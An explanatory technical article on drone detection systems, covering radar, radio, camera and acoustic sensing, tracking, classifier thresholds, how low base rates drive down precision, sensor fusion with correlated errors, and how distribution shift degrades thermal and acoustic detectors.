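# Drone detection as a case of machine-learning perception in an adversarial open world

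## How a drone detector turns a signal into an alarm

A drone detector is a set of sensors and software that reports when and where a small uncrewed aircraft is flying nearby. A counter-drone system adds a means of responding, such as a phone call to air traffic control, a jammer or a gun. Armies, airports, prisons and the organisers of large sporting events use such systems, and demand for them has grown with the supply of cheap drones. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2019) counted at least 95 countries with military drones. Before the 2026 football World Cup was half over, US federal agencies had seized more than 600 unauthorised drones near stadiums and event venues, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

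Many times a minute, the detector's software has to decide whether an echo, radio burst, patch of pixels or stretch of sound came from a drone. A false alarm can close a runway or, where weapons are used against drones, bring down the wrong aircraft, while a missed detection lets a drone through.

Engineers can try to tell drones from other objects with hand-written rules about size, height and speed. *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) points out that birds and small drones overlap on all of these quantities, so such rules separate the two poorly. The group, several of whom work for the radar maker Thales, ran the company's Gamekeeper radar for 24 hours at each of six sites in Britain and France. On average it formed between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour, a track being a series of sensor readings that the system attributes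 to one moving object. Nearly all of them were birds, cars and other ordinary traffic, and no operator could inspect each one. Detection systems therefore use a classifier, a program that assigns an input to a category such as drone, bird or aircraft. A learned classifier derives its rule from labelled examples and can pick up on patterns too intricate to write down by hand.

### What each sensor measures, and what escapes it

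A radar transmits radio waves and measures their reflections. The delay gives an object's distance, and the shift in frequency (the Doppler shift) gives its speed toward or away from the radar. Small drones are hard to detect partly because they reflect weakly. Ahmad and colleagues put the radar cross-section of the smallest drones, which expresses how strongly they reflect as an area, far below a hundredth of a square metre. Many drones also hover or fly slower than 10 metres a second, and so disappear among stationary and slow-moving clutter. Buildings can hide a drone flying at 30 to 150 metres. *Airport Ground-Based Aerial Object Surveillance Technologies for Enhanced Safety* (2025), a systematic review, lists small drones among the hazards that traditional radar cannot detect. A radar sensitive enough to detect them also picks up birds, which *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a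 Transformer Encoder* (2025) names as a source of false positives.

The best clue in the echo comes from the rotor, whose spinning blades add lines to the spectrum on either side of the line from the drone's body. Engineers call this pattern the micro-Doppler signature. A bird's wings move at a very different speed from a propeller and leave a different pattern. But the rotor's echo can be 15 to 20 decibels weaker than the body's, roughly a thirtieth to a hundredth of the power, so it becomes hard to distinguish from noise as the drone gets farther away. Plastic or carbon blades weaken it further. Roof fans and air-conditioning units also rotate and produce micro-Doppler signatures.

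A passive radio receiver picks up the control signals passing between pilot and drone and the data coming back, and the form of the signal can reveal the drone's model. This works well when somebody is flying the drone by remote control, although *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a proposal for combining sensors, lists encrypted links and frequency hopping (rapid switching between channels) as difficulties. The method fails when the drone follows a programmed route with its transmitter off, which is how malicious drones hide, according to *Multi-Sensor Integrated Sensing and Communication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026). Radar can find a silent drone if something illuminates the area with radio waves. Free frequency bands for dedicated radars are scarce, so the same paper proposes using the signals that 4G and 5G base stations already send.

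Cameras produce images, the evidence that people find easiest to check. A visible-light camera needs adequate light, a clear line of sight and reasonable weather. Thermal cameras record objects' heat and so work at night, while short-wave infrared cameras work by day and by night, as *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work. Fog degrades the image, and buildings block the view. In one common arrangement, a radar detects an object and directs a camera towards it to confirm what it is.

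Microphones pick up the rotors. A rotor with N blades turning at Ω revolutions a minute produces a tone at the blade-passing frequency,

f₀ = N × Ω / 60 hertz,

along with further tones at whole-number multiples of it. A two-bladed rotor at 6,000 revolutions a minute therefore hums at 200 hertz. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, an open-source acoustic detector, builds on this pattern and also sets out why the range is short: the sound level drops by 6 decibels with every doubling of distance, and the air absorbs the higher tones fastest. *DroneShield-AI* cites earlier work that reached 80 metres. Wind and traffic are the other problem. The acoustic part of *DroneShield-AI* itself had a false-alarm rate of 14.7% in urban conditions, near the top of the 8 to 15% that it cites from earlier work in realistic surroundings.

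Ahmad and colleagues say that only radar provides round-the-clock, all-weather coverage over long ranges. Some of them sell radars, but the limits of the other sensors support their claim. Because each kind of sensor has different blind spots, builders combine them, and *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* goes further by training a single network on radar and microphone data together. Even so, all four kinds of sensor would have trouble detecting a small drone on a programmed route, flying low between buildings on a foggy night beside a busy road.

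### One object, from echo to response

Suppose a quadcopter is two kilometres from a Gamekeeper radar, which refreshes its picture about every 0.27 seconds. The first stage is detection. At each refresh, the software compares the energy arriving from each small cell of distance and direction with the background noise, and keeps the cells that stand out. A common refinement is to raise and lower the cut-off with the noise, which keeps the rate of false detections steady. At this stage, the system has detected a blip but has not identified what produced it.

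Tracking joins the blips up. The tracker predicts where each object it is following should be by now, finds a detection near that place and corrects its estimate. In the Kalman filter, a standard method, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where the gain K reflects how far the sensor deserves trust compared with the model of motion. Shulman's version follows a drone's bearing and assumes that the bearing changes at a steady rate. Racing drones turn abruptly and break assumptions of this sort. When a tracker loses a drone and then finds it again, it may open a new track with a new number, and the system has to examine the object afresh.

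The detector classifies each track using micro-Doppler and the object's motion, meaning its speed, acceleration, height and path curvature. Flight patterns over a longer period can also help, since a drone on a survey mission may fly a neat hexagon, which a bird will not do. But these patterns take time to appear, and the tracker has to keep following the object throughout.

Identification is the separate step of establishing whose drone it is and whether it is hostile. A police drone and a smuggler's drone may be the same model and return the same echo, so telling them apart generally takes information from outside the sensor, such as a flight plan, a broadcast identity code or a call to a neighbouring unit. The drone's flight also offers some hints. A heavier load makes the rotors spin faster, so a sudden change in their speed may mean that the drone has released something. Military planners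 treat classification and identification as separate stages. *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed UAS*, a paper on defending NATO land forces, lists detection, classification and identification before the allocation of a response.

An operator or, in more automated systems, software then decides whether to act, with little time to do so. Ahmad and colleagues describe a drone heading for an airport's landing path at 15 metres a second. If the radar recognises it 1.8 kilometres out, controllers have two minutes to warn aircraft; at 3.6 kilometres they have four. In 25 trial flights, an experimental classifier first identified the object as a drone an average of 9.15 seconds after the start of its track. At 15 metres a second, a drone covers about 137 metres in that time.

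Detection and tracking usually run on formulas that engineers wrote and tuned, while machine learning has been adopted most in classification. The division isn't strict, since some systems use hand-written filters to discard unlikely blips before tracking and others merge tracking with classification. Failures are easier to diagnose in the hand-written parts. If a tracker loses a racing drone, an engineer can point to the assumption about motion that failed. A neural network's rule is spread across many numerical weights, so nobody can simply read off which drones it will miss. Errors also carry over to later stages, because an object that the detection stage drops never reaches the classifier.

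### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of mistake

The input to a learned classifier is often a spectrogram, a picture of how a signal's energy spreads over different frequencies as time passes. A convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to finding local patterns in images, passes the picture through layers of weighted sums and ends with one raw number for each category. Training consists of adjusting the weights, over many labelled examples, so that the correct category comes out ahead. A last step called softmax turns the raw numbers z into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

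score of category c = exp(z_c) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all categories j)

If the raw numbers for drone, bird and vehicle are 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores add up to 1 for any object, even one that belongs to none of the three categories.

The system needs a rule for turning scores into an alarm. If it picks the category with the highest score, it classifies the object in this example as a drone. If it raises an alarm only when the drone score exceeds 0.9, a threshold Ahmad and colleagues use as an illustration, the same object triggers no alarm. Scores also fluctuate. When the group ran three learned classifiers on the radar record of a single DJI Inspire 2 quadcopter, all three did reasonably well at identifying it as a drone with a threshold of 50%, but their scores rose and fell visibly as signal quality changed. Averaging scores over time or requiring several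 positive results in a row reduces the effect of these fluctuations, but either method delays the alarm by seconds.

Shulman's test of a convolutional network on recorded sound shows the effect of moving the threshold. The collection held 19,275 one-second clips, 2,420 with a drone and the rest with everyday noises or spoken words. Shulman gives the share of drone clips detected at three threshold settings. Over the whole collection, those shares equal approximately the following counts.

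| | Strict threshold | Middle threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone clips that raise an alarm | 2,270 | 2,343 | 2,360 |
| Drone clips that raise none | 150 | 77 | 60 |
| Drone-free clips that raise an alarm | 169 | 843 | 1,686 |
| Drone-free clips that raise none | 16,686 | 16,012 | 15,169 |

The detection rate is the share of the drones present that the system reports. Radar engineers call it the "probability of detection", and machine-learning researchers call it the "true-positive rate". At the strict threshold it is 2,270 out of 2,420, or 93.8%. The miss rate is the share of drones the system fails to report, here 6.2%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of drone-free inputs that the system reports as drones, here 169 out of 16,855, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are drones, here 2,270 out of 2,439, or 93%.

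The false-alarm rate is different from the share of alarms that are false. At the loose threshold the false-alarm rate is 10%, but 1,686 of the 4,046 alarms, about 42%, are false. Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how often a drone is present in the inputs. About one clip in eight in Shulman's collection contains a drone, and the same network would have lower precision at a site where drones are rarer.

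Each column of the table is an operating point, meaning a threshold and the detection and false-alarm rates it produces. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one detects 90 more drone clips and adds 1,517 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of a missed drone and of an alarm, so more training data can't settle it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

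That single number can mislead because it covers every threshold, including many that would produce more alarms than an operator could handle. Shulman's network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) working from hand-designed summaries of the sound had similar areas, 0.991 and 0.966. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the network detected 93.8% of the drone clips and the forest detected 72.3%.

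The detection rate also depends on what counts as one input. In the 25 radar trials, the experimental classifier correctly identified the drone in 83% of the updates in which the drone had a track, and it had a 98% chance of doing so at least once. A seller could advertise either number as the detection rate. Neither accounts for drones that the radar never tracked, because Ahmad and colleagues deliberately scored the classifier separately from the earlier stages.

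### What the counts take for granted

Filling in the table required knowing beforehand which of Shulman's clips contained a drone. Such independent knowledge of what an observed object was is called ground truth. In radar trials, it comes from a GPS unit aboard the test drone. Birds carry no such unit unless researchers pay to tag them, so most of the objects in a radar's view have no ground truth.

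The rates also hold only for data that resemble the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. The drone-free clips used to train Shulman's network contained everyday noises and spoken words, and a microphone on a windy airfield roof would pick up a different mix of sounds.

A drone detector also works in an open world, where inputs may belong to categories absent from the training data, such as a home-built aircraft with an unusual rotor arrangement or a party balloon. Some of this novelty comes from adaptive adversaries, opponents who change their equipment or behaviour in response to the detector, for instance by fitting guards around the rotors to hide their micro-Doppler signature. Ahmad and colleagues warn that opponents can also exploit a system's background assumptions. If a detector suppresses alarms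 near busy roads because most moving objects there are cars, an opponent who learns this can fly a drone along the road.

Operators can notice some of the resulting errors. After a false alarm, for example, an operator checks the camera and sees a gull. A silent failure is an error that produces no warning, low confidence score or other sign that something went wrong. If a classifier gives a drone a score of 0.95 for "bird", the operator's screen looks the same as if a bird had flown past.

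## Why rare drones produce mostly false alarms

Shulman's convolutional network had a precision of 93% at its strict threshold, on a collection in which about one clip in eight contained a drone. Outside a war, few sites have a base rate close to that. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded 601 drone sightings near US airports between April and June 2026, according to *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* (Khan, 2026). That is six or seven a day nationwide, and some sightings may be mistakes. General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, reported between one and two incursions a day across military installations (Breaking Defense, 2025). Most bases therefore go most days without a known drone, while their detectors keep classifying birds, cars and gusts of wind.

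### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector examines N inputs, and a share b of them, the base rate, contain a drone. With a detection rate d, those inputs produce d × b × N true alarms. The remaining (1 − b) × N inputs contain no drone and, with a false-alarm rate f, produce f × (1 − b) × N false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels N and leaves

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

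This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for how probable a cause is once its effect has appeared, applied here to alarms.

A hypothetical site has one microphone, and its classifier gives a result every second. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, and drones are audible for 600 of them. The classifier raises an alarm in 90% of the seconds with a drone and 1% of the seconds without one, which produces 540 true alarms and about 25,900 false ones. Precision is about 2%, so an operator who checked every alarm would find no drone about 49 times out of 50.

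A higher detection rate barely helps. If the microphone caught every audible second, precision would rise only to 2.3%. The reason is easier to see when the formula compares true alarms with false ones:

true alarms / false alarms = (d / f) × (b / (1 − b)).

At this site the last factor is about 1/4,300, so d has to be more than about 4,300 times f for true alarms to outnumber false ones. Since d cannot exceed 1, nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering f. For 50% precision, the detector can raise at most 540 false alarms a month, a false-alarm rate near 0.0002, which is about a fiftieth of the original. For 90% precision, it can raise at most 60, a rate near 0.00002.

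Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about intrusion detection, the search for break-ins to computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, but warns that precision is also misleading if rare cases make up a larger share of the test set than they do in real life.

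Drones are often much more common in test sets than at real sites. The radio classifier in *DroneShield-AI* had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.99 out of 1. It missed 13 of 1,776 stretches of signal with a drone and raised false alarms on 14 of 384 without one, a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. That rate barely lowers the F1 score because more than four-fifths of the test inputs contained a drone. At the hypothetical site's base rate, the same error rates would reduce precision from 99% to 0.6%.

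*Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) describes a harder test from the Ukrainian front, using nine-second clips from the acoustic-detection firm Zvook. About 5% of the clips contained a small drone. The best combination of networks had a detection rate of 73.9% and a precision of 92.7%, which implies roughly 150 false alarms among some 52,000 other clips, or 0.3%. At that rate, a microphone running round the clock would raise about 27 false alarms a day. Soldiers under constant drone attack might tolerate that, but guards at a prison that sees one drone a month probably wouldn't. The rate may be higher at ground level, because most of the clips without a small drone came from microphones on communication towers. If all the false alarms came from the 2,549 noise clips recorded near the ground, the rate there would be almost 6%.

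In July 2018, the FAA sent a letter advising airports against obtaining counter-drone systems, after tests in which the systems produced many false sightings (Insurance Journal, 2018). The FAA's *Attachment 3 UAS Detection Technical Considerations*, a checklist for detection systems, warns that a site will probably need dedicated, specially trained staff to help identify false positives.

Short trials give a poor idea of that workload. When INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo Airport in 2021, they gave a system 50 points for detecting the drone and deducted 3 for each false positive. A system could raise sixteen false alarms during a test and still have a positive score on those two items. The organisers built each test around a drone flight, so the counts cannot show how many alarms the same equipment would raise in a quiet week.

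### A detector tested at a fixed false-alarm rate

In *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation*, Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) designed their evaluation for settings where drones are rare. They first fixed the false-alarm rate, then measured how many drone sounds the network still detected.

They trained mainly on recordings from their own array of eight microphones, set in a cube with 15-centimetre edges. The array recorded 71 hours of drones and 380 hours of background, including eight whole sessions reserved for testing. They also trained on public drone recordings, some of them from an echo-free chamber, and on drone-free effects from a commercial sound library.

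The group compared six ways of training the same 18-layer network, which classifies one second of sound at a time. One started from random weights. The other five started from weights already trained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled everyday sounds, and four of those five also used artificially altered recordings. The alterations imitated other microphones, mixed in background noise, blanked out bands of frequencies and shifted the pitch of the drones. The fully augmented version used all four alterations. Because chance affects training, the group trained each configuration ten times and reported averages.

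They ran drone-free audio from the held-out sessions through each trained network and set its threshold at the score that 1% of those seconds exceeded. They used the same threshold for every other test. The detection rates were as follows.

| Test recordings | Random start | AudioSet start | AudioSet start, fully augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sessions, same microphones | 0.860 | 0.920 | 0.921 |
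| Separate campaign at Berne, Germany, same microphones | 0.816 | 0.892 | 0.883 |
| Unfamiliar microphones and places | 0.701 | 0.783 | 0.825 |

Pretraining on AudioSet helped most. Augmentation helped mainly with unfamiliar microphones. The bottom row averages five collections with very different results. In two of them, every configuration detected more than 98% of the drone seconds. In the hardest, which includes audio from the web, the detection rate was 0.166 when training started from random weights and 0.662 with full augmentation, so even the best version missed about a third of the drone seconds. The group suspects that differences in drones and equipment, along with distortion from audio compression, explain the misses. The next section covers a similar problem with camera networks and unfamiliar images.

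The false-alarm rate also varied with the surroundings. The fully augmented network's rate stayed at 1.0% on 17,506 clips of street traffic, but was 2.5% on ESC-50, a public collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound. The unaugmented network that started from AudioSet had a rate of 1.9% on ESC-50. The version best at detecting unfamiliar drones was therefore also the most prone to false alarms on unfamiliar noise. Many of the false alarms came from a few sources that, like rotors, make a steady hum or buzz. The network reported a drone in 16.8% of the washing-machine seconds, 16.2% of the chainsaw seconds, 14.3% of the insect seconds and 8.9% of the vacuum-cleaner seconds. A threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on average could give a far higher rate at an airfield next to a sawmill.

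Reuter and colleagues point out that a 1% false-alarm rate means about 36 one-second false alarms an hour if each is counted separately, which they consider possibly too many for a microphone used alone. An operator could raise the threshold, but this shortens the detection range, because distant drones sound faint and tend to receive lower scores. Even at a 1% rate, the fully augmented network detected 99% of drone seconds within 50 metres, about half between 100 and 150 metres, and almost none beyond 150 metres, a distance a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers in ten seconds. The hypothetical site needs a rate near 0.02% for half its alarms to be real, so its range would be even shorter.

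### Listening longer and merging alarms

Giving the classifier more audio for each decision is one way to ease the trade-off. Reuter and colleagues tested the fully augmented network on two-second windows, with a new threshold set so that 1% of drone-free windows still raised an alarm.

| Distance from microphone | Detection rate, 1 s windows | Detection rate, 2 s windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 m | 0.990 | 0.977 |
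| 50–100 m | 0.805 | 0.855 |
| 100–150 m | 0.522 | 0.675 |
| 150–200 m | 0.026 | 0.128 |

The longer window made little difference close to the microphone but helped considerably farther out, probably because a faint drone that wind drowns out in one second may be audible in the next. It also halves the number of decisions, so the same 1% rate produces 18 false alarms an hour instead of 36, but it slows the response.

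Software can also merge alarms that occur close together, so that the operator sees one flight as one event. Merging alone can lower precision. Suppose the 600 drone seconds at the hypothetical site come from ten one-minute flights. Merging reduces the 540 true alarms to about ten events. If the false alarms occur at random, about one every 100 seconds, few are close enough to merge, and some 25,000 remain.

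Requiring persistence also helps. If the system reports an event only after three positive seconds in a row, and errors in successive seconds are independent, the chance that any three consecutive drone-free seconds all come out positive is 0.01³, or one in a million. That makes two or three false events a month against ten real ones, a precision near 80%. Each one-minute flight would almost certainly contain a long enough run of positives, provided the drone stayed close enough for a detection rate of 0.90. The rule misses more drones at a distance. A drone approaching at 15 metres a second crosses the band from 150 to 100 metres in little more than three seconds. With the one-second detection rate of 0.522, the chance of three positives in a row there is about 14%.

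The assumption of independence is also wrong for the sounds that cause the most trouble. A chainsaw, for example, usually runs for much longer than a second. At a false-alarm rate of 16.2% per second, an hour of sawing would produce about 13 runs of three or more consecutive positives, even if false alarms were independent from one second to the next. That is several times as many false events as the calculation predicted for the whole month. Merging helps more here, because it can combine an hour of scattered alarms into one. But a machine that hums steadily for an hour also passes most persistence tests.

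Vilhurin and colleagues use networks that make a separate prediction for each nine-second clip. They expect that using successive predictions together will reduce false positives, and list this among the improvements still to make.

### Requiring a second sensor to agree

A chainsaw may sound like a drone to an acoustic sensor, but a radar that tracks moving objects in the air should not report it. The radar can mistake birds for drones, but birds make little noise that resembles a rotor. It therefore seems sensible to raise an alarm only when both sensors report a drone.

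The formulas for two sensors are short. *Joint Detection Algorithm for Multiple Cognitive Users in Spectrum Sensing* (2023) gives them for radios that decide together whether a channel is in use, and they apply to any pair of detectors with independent errors. If both must agree, the rates multiply:

d = d₁ × d₂ and f = f₁ × f₂.

If a report from either is enough,

d = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) and f = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂).

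Both are special cases of the k-out-of-n rule, which raises an alarm when at least k of n sensors report a drone. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the general rule, also for independent sensors. Suppose the hypothetical site buys more sensors that have the same error rates as the microphone and can observe the same 600 drone seconds.

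| Rule | Miss rate | False alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 25,914 | 2% |
| Either of two | 1% | 51,569 | 1% |
| Both of two | 19% | 259 | 65% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 772 | 43% |

Requiring two sensors to agree removes 99% of the false alarms but nearly doubles the misses. Detection suffers more at the edge of their range. If each sensor detects a distant drone in 52% of seconds, both detect it in only 27%. Requiring agreement between any two of three sensors appears to offer the best trade-off in the table, but it requires buying a third sensor and depends even more heavily on the sensors being independent.

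That assumption fails when one cause affects several sensors. A roof fan hums and has spinning blades, so it could set off both a microphone and a radar that detects micro-Doppler. Small propeller aircraft could do the same, and Vilhurin and colleagues note that aircraft sounds occupy frequency bands similar to those of small drones. Distance can also make both sensors miss a drone, since it weakens the rotor's sound and its radar echo.

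Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, work out what shared causes do to the formula. Let ρ be the correlation between two sensors' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each sensor has a false-alarm rate f, the chance that both raise a false alarm at once is

f² + ρ × f × (1 − f).

For small f this is roughly f² + ρf, and the second term soon dominates as ρ grows. With f at 0.01, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the false alarms under the agreement rule, from 259 a month to 516. A correlation of 0.1 gives about 2,800 and cuts precision from 65% to 15%, if the detection rate stays at 81%. At 0.5, precision is below 4% and the second sensor helps very little.

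To see how large ρ can be, the group trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was between 0.71 and 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using different architectures or starting weights had little effect. The correlation was close to 1 for the images that the networks scored most decisively, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other was too. The group also imitated different sensors by showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different sides. This lowered the correlation further, but the errors were still not independent.

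These networks were given the same picture, or at least the same simple object, so the errors of a radar and a microphone should be less correlated, though how much less is hard to establish. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving that the correlation is small enough to ignore takes about as much test data as measuring the combined system's rare errors directly.

Correlation between the sensors' misses lowers the miss rate under the agreement rule and raises it under the either-of-two rule. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of combined AI agents, proves that positively correlated failures make it more likely that both of two components fail, and less likely that at least one does. Under the agreement rule, a drone escapes if at least one sensor misses it, so correlated misses bring the miss rate down from 19% towards the 10% of a single sensor. As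 the correlations rise, the pair behaves more like one sensor, in both its misses and its false alarms. Under the either-of-two rule, a drone escapes only if both sensors miss it, so correlated misses reduce the benefit of the second sensor. A correlation of 0.5 raises the miss rate from 1% to 5.5%.

Measurements on real drones are more encouraging than these calculations, but limited. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) cites early work in which adding sound to camera detection reduced false alarms, and several later systems that improved on a single sensor. It adds that most of these systems combine sensors without explicitly modeling how reliable each one is. *DroneShield-AI* has a working fusion stage but no accuracy figure for it, because its radio, sound and image data came from separate collections, recorded at different times. Estimating ρ requires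 recordings in which all the sensors observed the same scene. Research on self-driving cars has a similar gap. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that earlier research had paid little attention to simultaneous faults in several sensors. They also warn that fusion can hide a degraded sensor without identifying it.

A rule that required a radio receiver to confirm each detection would also miss nearly every drone flying with its transmitter off, however good the radar. Slides from the US Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate instead show radio, radar and acoustic sensors jointly directing a camera, with an operator looking at the picture.

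Reuter and colleagues suggest using microphones similarly, as an early cue with a relaxed threshold. At the looser of their two settings, a 5% false-alarm rate, one microphone would send the camera 180 false cues an hour. Merging would reduce that number but would not help when a drone is behind a roof or in fog, where the camera can't see it to confirm the cue. Dropping unconfirmed cues would miss that drone, while raising an alarm for them would bring back the microphone's false alarms. The choice depends on how much harm each error does, which a later section examines.

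## What happens when the site, sensor or weather changes

Reuter and colleagues' acoustic network raised more false alarms on unfamiliar everyday sounds than on the team's own recordings. Camera networks can lose far more accuracy at a new site, with a different camera or in snow.

### Changes in inputs, class frequencies and meanings

Let x stand for an input, such as an image, and y for its label, "drone" or "no drone". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It factors in two ways:

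p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y).

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). In the first, p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) is how probable each label is given the input. In the second, p(y) is how often each class occurs, so p(drone) is the base rate, and p(x | y) describes what members of a class look like. Distribution shift is a change in p(x, y), and the factors help identify which part changed.

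In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. When snow falls on an airfield, the camera's images turn white, but the correct label for any given image does not change.

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. If an army moves a detector from the front line to a quiet depot, drones become rare but look the same. According to *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022), practitioners typically assume either covariate shift or label shift.

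In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. Suppose a technician switches a thermal camera from showing warm objects as white to showing them as black. A white speck against a wall used to mean a warm motor, and now it means something colder than the wall.

Moving to a new site usually involves all of these changes at once, but label shift alone is fairly easy to correct if the operator knows the new base rate. A score of 0.9 from a classifier trained on equal numbers of drones and non-drones corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If only one input in 1,000 contains a drone, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. This correction assumes that the original scores were accurate probabilities.

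### Why reweighting cannot supply missing conditions

Covariate shift also has a standard remedy, importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. Training normally minimises the average loss, a number that expresses how wrong the classifier is on each example. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each example by

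w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x).

Weight each training image's loss by p_new(x)/p_train(x), where p_new(x) and p_train(x) are the probabilities of image x at the new site and in the training data. When the weighted losses are averaged over the training data, p_train(x) cancels, leaving the average loss at the new site. Suppose 90% of the training images have sky in the background and 10% have trees, while the new site has equal amounts of each. Sky images then get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and tree images get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Estimating these weights takes only unlabelled images from the new site.

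Suppose half the new site's images show snow and none of the training images do. For snowy images p_train(x) is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and the training set has no snowy examples to give more weight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states the condition this violates, which is that every input that can occur in use must have had at least some minimum probability in training. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to inputs that training never covered. But the extension needs validation examples from the uncovered region, so someone still has to film drones in the snow and label the footage.

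Having very few training examples of a condition is hardly better than having none. If snow appears in 2 of 1,000 training images but in half the images at the new site, each of the two needs a weight of 250, and together they carry half the total weight in training. *Mandoline* (2021) shows the problem with simulated data in which every example in the new setting had a feature that few training examples had. It used weighting to estimate an average for the new setting. When the feature was rare enough in training, the weighted estimate was worse than one that ignored the shift.

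### Five thermal detectors on five test sets

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) measured how well thermal-image detectors trained on some collections of footage work on others. They trained the YOLOv8l network design five times, each time on different data. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") networks find objects in an image in a single pass and draw a box around each.

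The footage came from three public collections. CST Anti-UAV has about 238,000 frames from rotating platforms and from cameras mounted on drones. LRDDv3 has 29,630 frames that one drone filmed of other drones, with heat shown in false colours instead of grey. Hamburg2 has 66,438 frames from a FLIR camera and an InfraTec camera that filmed the same flights. Hamburg2's training footage comes from a harbour and its test footage from a university campus. Three detectors each learned from one whole collection, and the other two learned from the footage of a single Hamburg2 camera.

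The main score is average precision. In the main comparison, a predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 0.25 of the total area the two boxes covered. To calculate average precision, researchers rank the boxes from highest score to lowest and, at each correct box, note the precision so far, which is the fraction of boxes up to that point that are correct. They then add these precisions and divide by the number of drones in the test set. For example, if there are four drones and the ranked boxes are correct, correct, false and correct, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4. The average precision is 2.75/4, or 0.69, because the drone that the detector never found adds nothing to the sum. A perfect detector scores 1.

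| Trained on | Tested on CST | Hamburg2 | FLIR only | InfraTec only | LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.751 | 0.543 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.002 |
| FLIR only | 0.277 | 0.609 | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.001 |
| InfraTec only | 0.131 | 0.622 | 0.614 | 0.690 | 0.095 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.619 | 0.418 |

Transfer between two datasets can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. The detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.746 on Hamburg2, but the one trained on Hamburg2 scored 0.002 on LRDDv3. False colour may be part of the reason, but the datasets also differ in camera position and scenery, and Lenhard and colleagues could not separate these causes. The two Hamburg2 cameras allow a closer comparison because they filmed the same drones. The InfraTec detector did almost as well as the FLIR detector on FLIR images (0.614 against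 0.625), but the FLIR detector did much worse than the InfraTec detector on InfraTec images (0.459 against 0.690). The cameras differ in resolution, optics, processing and viewpoint, any of which could contribute.

With an alarm threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed between 53.7% and 78.3% of the drones even in test footage from their own collection or camera. The CST detector missed 53.7% of the drones in CST, 63.9% in Hamburg2, 93.4% in the InfraTec images and 99.9% in LRDDv3. The Hamburg2 detector missed almost every drone in LRDDv3, but its share of false alarms was zero because it raised hardly any alarms.

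These miss rates depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the CST detector found 6.6% of the drones in InfraTec images. Its average precision was 0.543, which means that a lower threshold would have found roughly half of them, because average precision cannot exceed the highest detection rate that a detector reaches at any threshold. With the new camera, the detector still ranked the boxes partly correctly but gave them lower scores, so a threshold that suited the old camera rejected most of the drones. An engineer could use labelled footage from the new camera to choose a new threshold, but a newly equipped site may not have any.

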